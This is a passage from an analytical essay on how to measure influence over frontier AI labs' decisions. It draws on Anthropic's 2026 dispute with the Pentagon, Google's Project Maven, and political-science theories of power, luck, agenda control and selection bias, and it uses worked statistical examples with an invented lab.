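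| Replacing Claude in classified military systems | About 90% complete by September 10; no price given | The Pentagon (a party) |

Anthropic's figures are forecasts of what would happen without Lin's order. The government offered no evidence against them, which makes them more credible, but a company seeking an injunction has an incentive to predict severe harm. It has the opposite incentive when it talks to customers. On March 5, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. The forecasts and the assurance could both be true, because Hegseth's post barred contractors from all business with Anthropic, while the formal letter covered only their work for the Pentagon.

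Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions in business. That claim is stronger than the forecast, and no court has confirmed the amount. The evidence of smaller losses is more detailed. Lin's order mentions that a partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and that more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic worried questions.

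Amodei took a much bigger risk in February than Anthropic's later size suggests. Particle News, an aggregator, relays the company's report that its annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion that month to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A loss of $3 billion would be 21% of the first figure and 6% of the second. The growth doesn't prove that the threat was weak, because Lin had suspended the harshest measures for most of that period.

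It is less clear what the Pentagon lost. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the move had "been great", that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that xAI's Grok was far faster than both, but he would probably have defended the move either way. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed the military platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude might have been almost as slow on that platform, so giving it up may explain little of the difference.

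The government's action also hurt companies that had no part in the argument over weapons or surveillance. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced terminated contracts and had to re-engineer products that included Claude. Counting only the two sides' costs leaves out these losses.

Anthropic also had bargaining power in February because Claude was one of the few models available on classified networks, and losing it would have hurt the Pentagon. Michael has since admitted that relying on a single model was a mistake, whichever company had made it. The Pentagon now has several suppliers and could drop any one of them more easily, so the next lab to refuse its terms will have less bargaining power than Anthropic had.

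### A failed threat, or a warning to everyone else?

One reading of the dispute is that the American government could not change a private company's decision even with the president's help. Anthropic has kept its two bans, and it could afford to. On November 19 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The next day Michael was still telling CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk.

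On the other reading, the government cared more about influencing other labs than about changing Anthropic's decision. The Pentagon could have changed suppliers through ordinary procurement, so the extra punishment must have had another purpose, and Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of the company. If every other lab then dropped its own limits, the government got the terms it wanted from all of them except Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the measures threatened to chill debate about AI's risks.

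Lin's conclusion is about what the government intended. To show that the example worked, we would need to know other labs would have insisted on limits without it, and the timing casts some doubt on that. Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" wording for all AI contracts seven weeks before he punished anyone. At the February meeting he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He was bargaining and may have exaggerated, but if he was right, the other labs didn't need a warning.

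Competition could also explain their behaviour, even if they felt no fear. OpenAI announced its own classified deal on the night of the ban, and it had an obvious reason to sign because its rival had just lost a customer.

It isn't clear how much OpenAI gave up. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says Pentagon deal includes strict safeguards for classified AI use* (2026), the company said its contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, and had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a risk, which suggests it was not thoroughly intimidated. It repeated the three limits in principles it published in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*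 (2026).

In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's contract "80% safety theater". Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival, but The Decoder reports that legal experts also doubt the contract's limits mean much without explicit exceptions to lawful use. Newsmax, citing an anonymous source, reports that another company's contract calls for human oversight of autonomous missions and respect for constitutional rights. Those terms resemble what Anthropic asked for, but a promise to respect constitutional rights may add nothing to a promise to obey the law.

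So far, good evidence supports the first reading on the two bans, but the second reading is unproven. Most rivals would probably have accepted the Pentagon's wording anyway, though the punishment may have discouraged some from pressing for more.

The contracts could settle much of this, especially any clause on commercial data. Amodei argues that a gap in current law could let the government conduct mass surveillance with commercial data sets. If OpenAI's contract forbids this even where it is legal, OpenAI won a limit that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. If the contract forbids only illegal surveillance, the Pentagon got all lawful uses in different wording.

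Dated drafts would help show what caused any change. Suppose three of four rival labs wanted a strict surveillance ban in January but only one still had it in the signed contract, so the share fell from 0.75 to 0.25. If the same labs kept such bans in their contracts with civilian customers over the same months, a general change in their views could not explain the fall, but Hegseth's order of January 9 might. To separate the effect of the order from that of Anthropic's punishment, we would need to know whether the bans disappeared before February 24, when Hegseth first threatened Anthropic with the designation, or after the punishment began on February 27. Messages in which a lab's lawyers cited Anthropic's treatment as a reason to concede would be stronger evidence.

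Some of this evidence may be obtainable. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes The Intercept's lawsuit for records of the Pentagon's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". This shows what the Pentagon asked for but not what OpenAI conceded. Even a complete set of drafts would miss any lab that saw what happened to Anthropic and never asked for a limit.

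## When do wins and losses misstate an actor's influence?

Google, OpenAI and the other companies that signed up for classified military work in 2026 can all say they got a contract they wanted. A tally of wins and losses would count a win for each of them, including any that guessed what the Pentagon would insist on and asked for exactly that.

### Chameleons and satellites

Dahl called a senator who guesses which side will win and then joins it a "chameleon". If he always guessed correctly, the Senate would pass every bill he voted for and reject every bill he voted against. He would therefore come first in Dahl's ranking, even though the Senate has power over him rather than the reverse.

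A satellite follows one powerful colleague instead of the majority. Senators Clyde Hoey and Walter George both ranked in the top third on foreign policy and on taxes. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey copied George, but he asked readers to suppose that he did. If George was also the most powerful senator, as nearly every seasoned observer believed, Hoey would rank as high as George without influencing anyone.

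Larkspur, the invented lab, adopted four of ten proposals to delay a release. Suppose a second director, D, always waits until the chief executive's view is clear and then votes the same way. D backs the four proposals that succeeded and opposes the six that failed, so D's difference in probabilities is 4/4 − 0/6 = 1.00. The best score among the other actors was 0.58.

Dahl's remedy was to find out what each senator did before the vote. If a senator merely joined the winners, the researcher treats him as having done nothing about that bill. Inaction cancels out of Dahl's formula, so the score uses only the bills on which the senator worked for one side. If Larkspur's minutes show that D spoke before the chief executive on just two of the ten proposals, the researcher can no longer rely on D's perfect score, because two observations are too few to rank D.

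Dahl thought such records rarely existed for past sessions of the Senate, and probably never in large numbers. He wondered which institutions would have them if the Senate didn't. Frontier labs may be better documented, because their staff argue in dated emails and chat messages, but outsiders seldom see these unless there is a lawsuit.

Dates also don't help identify a chameleon who guesses the outcome early. D could email her support for a delay a week before the meeting because she has heard that the chief executive is leaning that way. Looking at times when the supposed leader changed sides can help identify a satellite. If Hoey always moved soon after George, and George never moved after Hoey, that would be decent evidence that Hoey was following George. Some of the later signatures on OpenAI's staff letter in November 2023 probably came from chameleons.

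### Luck

A chameleon changes its position to match the result, but an actor with a sincere, constant position can also get what it wants without causing it. Barry called this luck. In his example, which *Power and Luck* repeats, Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do. Mexico therefore gets its way more often, which makes it luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. For Barry, an actor's power depends on how much opposition it could overcome.

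Luck in this sense need not be random. Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if society works in a way that regularly gives the group what it wants without its having to act. In an interview with Zan Boag, he said the idea came partly from British farmers after the Second World War. They made up about 2% of voters and weren't concentrated in marginal constituencies, yet both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation was that farming was strategically important, so the government's interests coincided with the farmers'.

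*Power and Luck*, by Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund, argues that the word "luck" obscures too much. Lukes and Haglund argue that business owners constrain politicians just by going about their business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on the economy. They also doubt that luck can explain why the same people benefit year after year. Dowding replies that he never meant chance. He agrees that privilege reproduces itself, but thinks we need to know whether people are working to preserve it or it persists without their effort, because each would call for a different response.

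Dowding proposes a test that both sides could accept. If a group is lucky but not powerful, it won't be able to respond when somebody challenges its interests. We therefore learn little about farmers' power from the years when they got their subsidies, and would learn much more from a year when a government tried to cut them. Likewise, a cloud company that rents servers to a lab gets what it wants every time the lab trains a bigger model. We would learn more about the company's influence from a pause in training, when the lab's plans conflict with the company's interests.

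Campaigners can also get what they want through luck rather than influence. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes an April 2018 boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university. Fifty signatories said they would not work with any part of KAIST because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott may have stopped a weapons programme, or KAIST may have promised not to do something it never intended to do.

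Researchers have tried to use formal models to separate influence from luck. In *Between Power and Luck*, Selck and Steunenberg (2004) measured how close European Union laws came to what the European Parliament wanted, then asked whether the Parliament had brought this about or other institutions had wanted much the same. They found that the Parliament had been rather influential under co-decision, a procedure that lets it block a law.

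### How often would an actor win by luck alone?

Suppose Anna sits on a committee of three that decides by majority vote, and each member is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Anna loses only when both of the others vote against her, which happens 25% of the time, so she wins 75% of the time. But her vote is decisive only when the other two disagree, which happens 50% of the time.

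Suppose Ben is not on a committee, and nobody on it knows he exists. He flips a coin to decide what he wants, so he has a 50% chance of wanting whatever the committee does. *Voting in the European Union* makes the same point about a "dummy", a voter whose vote can never matter, and treats the amount by which a voter's chance of getting the result they voted for exceeds 50% as the sign of influence.

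Anna's two figures fit together exactly. Half the time she is decisive and always wins. The other half, her colleagues have already settled the matter, and she has the same 50% chance as Ben. In the form given by Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, the rule is:

chance of prevailing = 1/2 + 1/2 × chance of being decisive

For Anna, this gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The formula also works in reverse, so someone who prevails 60% of the time would be decisive 20% of the time.

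The formula works only if everyone's position is independent of everyone else's, which is rarely true of people who work at the same company, read the same test results and own the same shares. Kirsch also analyses a committee whose members share a mood. For each proposal, we draw a probability at random between 0 and 1, and every member votes yes with that probability. Some proposals are therefore popular with nearly everyone, and others with almost nobody. The table compares the two assumptions and adds an outsider who either flips a coin or shares the committee's mood.

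| Committee | Positions | A member prevails | A member is decisive | An outsider prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 members | Independent | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 members | Shared mood | 83% | 33% | 70% |
| 101 members | Independent | 54% | 8% | 50% |
| 101 members | Shared mood | 75% | 1% | 75% |

When 101 members share a mood, each gets the result she wants 75% of the time, but her vote changes the result on about one proposal in a hundred. The outsider, who has no vote, gets the desired result just as often. An actor with a 75% win rate could therefore decide half of all questions or none.

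### When rich and middle-income Americans disagree

An obvious way to correct for shared opinions is to exclude the decisions on which everyone agreed. This can substantially change estimates of influence, as a dispute over American politics shows.

The 1,779 policy issues in Gilens and Page's model came from survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about specific proposed changes in federal policy. For each change, Gilens estimated support among people at the 50th and 90th percentiles of income. The higher-income group stood in for the truly wealthy, although its household income was only about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. He also counted the powerful interest groups on each side and checked whether the change took place within four years.

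When the model contained only average citizens, their support strongly predicted policy, with an estimated effect of 0.64. After the researchers added the rich and the interest groups, the estimated effect for average citizens fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, while the effect for the rich fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. With the other groups held neutral, a proposal's chance of adoption more than doubled as support among the rich rose from 20% to 80%, but stayed near 30% however many average citizens were in favour.

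Gilens and Page write that ordinary Americans often get what they want because they often agree with the rich. They call this "democracy by coincidence". In Barry's terms, average citizens are lucky. But Gilens and Page also write that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organized interests, it generally loses.

*When do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien) checked that last claim on the same data. Majorities of the rich and of the middle agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals (90%), favouring 978 and opposing 616. They disagreed on the other 185.

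| Who favoured the change | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rich | 40 | 67 | 37% |
| Only the middle | 20 | 58 | 26% |

The rich won when the government adopted a change that only they favoured or failed to adopt one that only the middle favoured. This happened 40 + 58 = 98 times (53%), and the middle won the other 87 (47%). A gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The rich did little better on the 101 proposals where support in the two groups differed by at least ten percentage points, winning 56.

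The rich dominate in the full sample but win only about half of the disagreements, and both results are correct. Most of the evidence for the influence of the rich comes from proposals on which the majorities agreed but one group was more supportive than the other, so restricting the sample to disagreements discards that evidence. When both groups were in favour, the government adopted 44% of the proposals that the rich liked more and 35% of those that the middle liked more. When both were opposed, it adopted 17% of those that the rich disliked more and 28% of those that the middle disliked more.

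The 53% also understates the advantage the rich had. Most proposals fail, and the middle opposed more of the disputed ones (107, against 78 for the rich), so it had more chances to win simply because a proposal failed. If neither group had any influence and the government adopted 32% of proposals whoever favoured them, the rich would have won about 87 times instead of 98. If each group had sought change equally often, the adoption rates in the table would give the rich 56% of the wins.

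A better method is to compare the adoption rates directly, as Dahl did with pairs of senators. The difference between 37% and 26% suggests a modest advantage for the rich. Branham and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant at p = 0.05, but a two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.09, so the evidence isn't strong. With only 185 cases, the true win rate of the rich could plausibly be from 46% to 60%.

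Branham and colleagues refute the claim that the majority "generally" loses to people at the ninetieth percentile, because it won 87 of 185 disputes. They don't show that the middle has much influence, since a group with no influence would also win about half of these disputes, as Ben did with his coin. They also point out that an even split isn't obviously fair, because theories of elections predict that politicians will follow the voter in the middle.

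Other researchers have reached similarly undramatic results. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, found a small advantage for the rich in cross-country data. None of these studies can measure how often billionaires get the policies they want, because the surveys include too few of them.

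A researcher studying a lab should therefore report both samples. The full sample shows whether a group's enthusiasm makes a decision more likely, and the disagreements show who gives way. Recording how strongly people felt is also useful, because a director who slightly prefers June to July hasn't lost much if the release slips to July.

### Which disputes does anyone fight?

Pollsters ask about a proposal whether or not anyone fights over it, but a dispute inside a company enters the record only if someone pursues it. Because people choose which disputes to pursue, the recorded ones are not a random sample.

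The law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein worked out the consequences for lawsuits in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose a plaintiff sues for $1 million, and a trial would cost each side $100,000 more than settling. If the plaintiff thinks she has a 70% chance of winning, she will accept any settlement above $600,000. If the defendant agrees with that estimate, he will pay up to $800,000 to avoid a trial, so they settle. They go to court only if her estimate of her chances exceeds his by more than 20 percentage points.

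Gaps that large are unlikely in one-sided cases, because both lawyers can see who would win. They are more common in close cases, where one side may honestly put its chance of winning at 65% while the other side puts it at 35%. The cases that reach trial are therefore mostly close ones, which each side wins about half the time. Priest and Klein concluded that win rates at trial tend towards 50% whether the law favours plaintiffs or defendants.

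The table applies the idea to two invented labs. At each, staff object to 100 decisions.

| | Lab with strong staff | Lab with weak staff |
|---|---|---|
| Executives concede without a fight | 70 | 10 |
| Staff drop the matter without a fight | 10 | 70 |
| The two sides fight to the end | 20 | 20 |
| Staff win the fight | 10 | 10 |
| Staff get their way in total | 80 | 20 |

Staff at one lab got their way four times as often as staff at the other, though both won half of their disputes. Counting only disputes would miss this difference. For the same reason, we can infer little about influence from the even record in Anthropic's two court cases against the government.

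The drift towards 50% depends on conditions that labs may not meet. Priest and Klein assumed that both sides have equal stakes. A company that fears setting a precedent will settle its weak cases and fight only the strong ones, so it will win most of its trials. The sides must also be about equally informed. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any win rate at trial is possible if one side knows more than the other. Executives and senior engineers at a lab may know roughly the same things, but an outside critic usually knows much less than the company. Win rates in disputes between critics and labs could therefore be far from 50% without showing who is stronger.

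An actor's win rate can overstate its influence if it takes positions only when it expects to win. Gilens and Page discuss a study by Mark Smith of 2,364 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a public stand. The Chamber's success rate seems to have been fairly high, but they warn that it would be a valid measure of influence only if the Chamber chose its stands without considering its chances. Similarly, an investor who speaks up at board meetings only when most of the board already agrees will have an excellent record, even if speaking up never changes a decision.

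### Which results become public?

Outsiders can underestimate staff influence at a lab because losses are more likely than wins to become public. Most wins are quiet because the company changes its plan and everybody goes back to work, while staff who lose are more likely to resign or talk to reporters. Suppose staff win 60 of 100 internal disputes over safety, and 5% of wins and 25% of losses become public. Outsiders would hear about 3 wins and 10 losses, so they would see staff winning 23% of disputes instead of 60%.

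Anyone who knew how often each kind of result leaks could correct for this:

true odds of winning = observed odds × (share of losses that leak / share of wins that leak)

Here the observed odds of a win are 3 to 10, or 0.3. Losses leak five times as often as wins, so the true odds are 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is a win rate of 60%. This estimate depends heavily on the leak ratio. With the same 3 wins in 13, the true win rate would be 38% if losses leaked only twice as often as wins, and 75% if they leaked ten times as often.

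Publicly known disputes can also overstate staff influence, because companies like to announce decisions that make them look careful. Suppose staff win 20 of 100 disputes, the company publicises half of those wins, and 10% of the losses leak. Outsiders then see 10 wins and 8 losses, and think staff win most disputes.

Nobody seems to have good estimates of these rates for frontier labs. Researchers could estimate them by taking internal disputes that became public for an unrelated reason, such as a lawsuit, and checking how many the press had reported at the time. The documents from Elon Musk's case against OpenAI might allow a rough attempt, although they are only a partial record. Interviews would help if they included people who stayed at the company, since those who left in protest remember a different set of disputes.

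### Opposition and demands that aren't sincere

The calculations so far use people's stated preferences, which may differ from their real ones. A director might vote against a release she supports, knowing it will pass anyway, so that regulators will think the board is independent. The record then shows a loss for her, even though she got the result she wanted. Conversely, colleagues who fought bitterly in private may present a decision as unanimous, so the record shows no dispute.

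People who expect to bargain often ask for more than they want. Larkspur's head of safety, who asked for a six-month delay and got two months, scored 0.33 on preference attainment. If she wanted only two months and asked for six because she expected the chief executive to haggle, her true score is 1.00. A colleague who wanted six months but asked for two because he thought six was hopeless would score 1.00, though his true score would be 0.33. The change in distance is two months in every case, so reporting it avoids this problem, but it still doesn't show who moved the date.

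We can learn what actors really want from what they give up. In the Pentagon talks, Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but risked a great deal of business to keep two bans, which is good evidence that it really wanted those two. Private messages help as well. Emil Michael's "very close" email to Amodei suggests that the two sides were closer than their public positions implied.

### Google and Project Maven

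The best-known victory of AI company staff over their management raises nearly all of these problems. In March 2018, news came out that Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Belfield reports that 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it in April. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out building weapons. In October, it withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud computing contract.

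The employees weren't chameleons, because they took their position two months before the decision. They probably weren't just lucky either, because Google's managers evidently wanted military business. The company had already taken the Maven contract and was competing for JEDI. Its staff also had strong bargaining power. Belfield cites a report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, and he quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, as saying that "researchers individually have a lot of power" because there aren't enough of them.

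The evidence that staff influenced Google is weaker for JEDI. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. It might therefore have withdrawn, or lost the bid, even if nobody had protested.

The employees' letter asked Google to cancel Maven and promise never to build warfare technology. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, and its principles still allowed other military work. Whether this was a full or partial win depends on how literally the employees meant their demand, and 3,000 people probably meant different things.

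Maven is also famous partly because the staff won. Belfield set out to describe notable achievements, although he includes less successful campaigns, such as those against technology companies' work with US immigration agencies. In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, Google's staff learned of a secret project to build a censored search engine for China. Two employees complained that organizing against one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Winning the argument over the Maven contract hadn't given staff a say in which projects Google started.

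In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who had once told researchers to vote with their feet, announced the change with another executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google made new agreements with the Pentagon in July 2025 and in 2026.

A researcher would misstate the employees' influence by scoring the dispute as a win in 2018, or as a loss based only on Google's policy in 2026. The ban lasted more than six and a half years, and the later reversal doesn't undo whatever work Google turned down in that time. But the reversal does show that the employees didn't gain lasting power over Google's military policy. Belfield was careful not to claim that they had, writing in 2020 that activism had "temporarily paused" the relationship between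 the US military and technology firms, and had perhaps complicated it for good.

It is harder to say why the employees' win didn't last. Staff may have become easier to replace or less united, or Google may have had more to lose by staying out of a market its rivals were entering. Some employees may have changed their minds about military work. The policy change is consistent with all of these explanations, but each implies a different level of staff influence today.

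No public dispute comparable to the one in 2018 preceded the 2025 change. A list of public disputes between Google and its staff would therefore include the staff's victory over Maven but omit the decision that reversed much of it.

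## How can an actor shape a decision without open conflict?

When Google dropped its ban on weapons work in 2025, its staff may have agreed, expected to lose a fight, or learned of the change too late to start one. We can't tell which from a list of disputes. Influence without open conflict matters at frontier labs, where investors and suppliers seldom overrule anyone in public.

### Adjusting before anyone objects

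A decision-maker can guess how another actor will respond to a plan and change the plan in advance. Baldwin traces this idea to the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who described a "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. In 1953, Herbert Simon treated it as a problem for measuring power, because the decision-maker changes the plan before the act that is supposed to cause the change. The act may never happen, which is one reason Nagel defined power by preferences instead of acts.

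The guess about what the other actor wants also has to be right. If Larkspur's chief executive cancels a product because she wrongly believes her biggest customer would hate it, the customer's real preference had no effect on her. A researcher therefore needs evidence that the expectation changed the plan, and that the plan would have been different if the other actor had wanted something else. A dated draft and a memo explaining the change would help with the first. The best evidence for the second is what happens to similar plans after the other actor changes its mind.

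An actor can shape a decision without doing anything if the company anticipates its objections. OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to leave its nonprofit in control comes close to a documented example. The company cited its discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have sued but had not. However, those discussions also let the officials tell OpenAI what they disliked, so the company may not have had to anticipate their objections.

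Anthropic acted to limit the influence of public shareholders before it had any. As the company prepared to list its shares in 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that these shareholders' demand for profits would test its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic had already set up a company to hold the founders' controlling share, and that the seven founders decide by majority how to vote it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that after most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers.

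In the filing, Anthropic justified the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reporters, not the filing, described the structure as protection from investors, though a guaranteed majority has no other obvious purpose. If the reporters are right, Anthropic expected pressure from investors and changed its rules to give them less say, which would show that a company can anticipate a reaction without giving in to it.

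Investors may have had more effect on how Anthropic described itself. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some investors might discount the stock because the company has a legal duty to balance their interests against its mission. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thought it played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. This is one commentator's reading, and lawyers tend to make any filing sound normal. A fairer test would compare the filing with what Anthropic told lawmakers or its staff in the same months.

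### Keeping a proposal off the agenda

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised Dahl for studying only the proposals that people in New Haven had openly made. They argued that an actor also has power if it has agenda control, the ability to keep a proposal from being considered at all.

Lukes's *Power* (1974, revised 2005) explains Bachrach and Baratz's theory of the "nondecision", a decision that suppresses a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. A nondecision can stop people from voicing a demand, or keep the demand from reaching anyone with authority. If neither works, officials can still wreck the new policy while carrying it out. In Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz found that the mayor and business leaders had deflected the demands of black residents by making a few appointments and setting up task forces on poverty.

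Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticizes the term "nondecision" for covering two different things: someone secretly blocking a proposal, and normal procedure happening to favour one side. At a lab, an executive who deletes an item from the board's agenda has used power over the board. Nobody has used that power if the board never gets to the item only because it meets four times a year.

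A researcher can detect agenda control by comparing the proposals people make with the ones that reach decision-makers. Suppose staff at Larkspur, an AI lab, draft forty proposals in a year, and half would reduce the income of the firm that rents the lab its servers.

| | Would cost the server firm money | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff draft | 20 | 20 |
| Board discusses | 4 | 14 |
| Board adopts | 2 | 7 |

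The board adopts half of the proposals it discusses in each column, so its votes don't appear to favor the server firm. But only 10% of the drafts that would cost the firm money succeed, compared with 35% of the others. Someone may be screening proposals on the firm's behalf, or the drafts that would cost it money may have been worse. To tell which, the researcher would have to read the 16 that disappeared and find out who dropped them. Even then, the count would miss any proposal that staff didn't bother to write.

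Anthropic's board nominations are one place where agenda control could arise. Nasdaq exempts the company from having an independent nominating committee because one shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. According to KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Nominating committees usually choose which candidates a board considers, so a seat on one can matter more than a vote on the final choice. There is no public evidence that she has kept any candidate from being considered.

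Ordinary shareholders may still use proposals to keep an issue on the agenda when they can't win the vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* points out that Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders on general matters, even together. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, but activist shareholders raised children's safety at annual meetings for years, even though their proposals lost. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

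### Gary and East Chicago

An issue that nobody raised is harder to study. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson proposed comparing similar places that differ in the strength of the actor suspected of keeping the issue quiet.

Lukes describes Crenson's main comparison, between Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary depended on one, US Steel, which had built the city.

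Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation for power was enough to keep people in Gary from raising the issue of air pollution. One campaigner remembered that the company's executives would agree that pollution was terrible "and pat you on the head", but would never take a side. He wished there had been a fight, because then something might have got done. The threat of state or federal action eventually forced Gary to address the issue, and Crenson thought US Steel influenced the resulting law without taking any action.

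Gary also had a strong party organisation, while East Chicago did not. Crenson therefore interviewed political leaders in 51 cities, and found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties generally held the issue back too, but where industry had that reputation, they made it more likely to come up. If Gary followed the same pattern, its party probably doesn't explain the delay.

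Baldwin makes a more serious objection. Lukes treats it as obvious that people would rather not breathe poison, but he repeatedly adds, in brackets, the assumption that clean air would not mean unemployment. Baldwin thinks this assumption "goes to the heart of the matter". Steelworkers wanted both clean air and jobs. If they thought they had to choose, their silence may have been a sensible trade rather than a sign of domination.

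The comparison with East Chicago is only a partial answer to his argument about jobs. East Chicago also had steelworkers who presumably wanted to keep their jobs, yet it acted on air pollution thirteen years before Gary. But a city with several employers depends less on any one of them, so acting may have been riskier in Gary. A trade-off between jobs and clean air also doesn't rule out influence by US Steel. If Gary's workers kept quiet because they expected the company to punish the city by cutting jobs, that is an anticipated reaction, but not if cleaner furnaces would have eliminated jobs whatever the company wanted. Employment figures for East Chicago's mills after 1949 would be useful evidence.

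### Shaping what people want

Bachrach and Baratz looked for people with grievances, and if they found none, they presumed that everyone agreed. Lukes thought they had missed the most effective use of power, which is to shape what people want so that they have no grievance. He had in mind ordinary means such as schooling, the mass media and control of information.

This idea is easy to abuse, because a researcher can dismiss any contented person as brainwashed. Lukes proposed watching what people do when the pressure on them eases or they get a way out. Hindus at the bottom of the caste system seemed to accept their place, but many converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which promised equality, and this is good evidence that they had never fully accepted it.

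The belief most worth studying at a frontier lab is that building the most capable models and making them safe are parts of the same job. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's filing describes a culture in which capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing". Employees who believe this have less reason to object to a new training run. Executives may have taught them this belief, or people who already held it may have been more likely to apply and stay.

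A researcher using a simple survey could easily mistake departures for changes of mind. Suppose Larkspur hires 100 people, of whom 40 hold this belief. Two years later, all 40 remain, but only 17 of the 60 doubters do. The share of believers has risen from 40% to about 70%, although nobody has changed their mind. To tell the difference, the researcher would need to question the same people at both times, including those who left.

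Even a real change of mind may not be a case of power. Lukes couldn't decide whether honest persuasion counts, because the person who argues causes the change but the listener freely accepts the reasons. Most people would say Larkspur's executives had dominated the doubters if they won them over by hiding bad test results, but not if they did it with good evidence.

### Concepts and methods

The political scientists who defended Dahl's approach, known as pluralists, thought much of this was impossible to test. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many others that didn't happen, and that an outsider who decides which of those matter is likely to find whatever he expects. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts people will complain and they don't, either somebody used power over them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

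Lukes replied that something can exist even if it is hard to prove. His better argument was that measuring influence in an open dispute also requires a counterfactual. When two actors disagree and one prevails, we can guess what would have happened otherwise because the loser said what it wanted. When nobody disagrees, the counterfactual has to come from other evidence. The pluralists were right to demand that evidence, but they assumed nobody could find it, and Crenson found it in East Chicago.

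Baldwin argues that Dahl's 1957 definition of power already covers influence without open conflict. The definition requires only that one actor get another to do something they would not otherwise do, which can be done by keeping a proposal from reaching them or by changing what they want. In *Misinterpreting Dahl on power* (2015), Baldwin adds that the definition implies nothing about what the other person wants and allows for indirect, long-term influence. Lukes has conceded that it covers all three "faces" of power, meaning winning disputes, controlling the agenda and shaping desires, but he still thinks it too broad to have guided Dahl's research in New Haven. Baldwin finds it ironic that textbooks call Dahl "one-dimensional", since Dahl once worked out how to derive some 14,000 types of influence.

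Baldwin seems right about this, so most of the disagreement is about method. Counting whose proposals and vetoes succeed will miss agenda control, whichever definition the researcher uses.

A smaller disagreement is over whether to define power in terms of interests. In 1974 Lukes defined power as affecting people in a way contrary to their interests. He withdrew this in 2005, since parents and teachers have power that often benefits children. According to Baldwin, Lukes still requires that power benefit whoever holds it, which makes it awkward to analyse a disaster such as Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. Dahl preferred to define power and interests separately. His approach suits the study of labs, because an investor might push a company into a decision that later ruins them both.

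### Investors and suppliers

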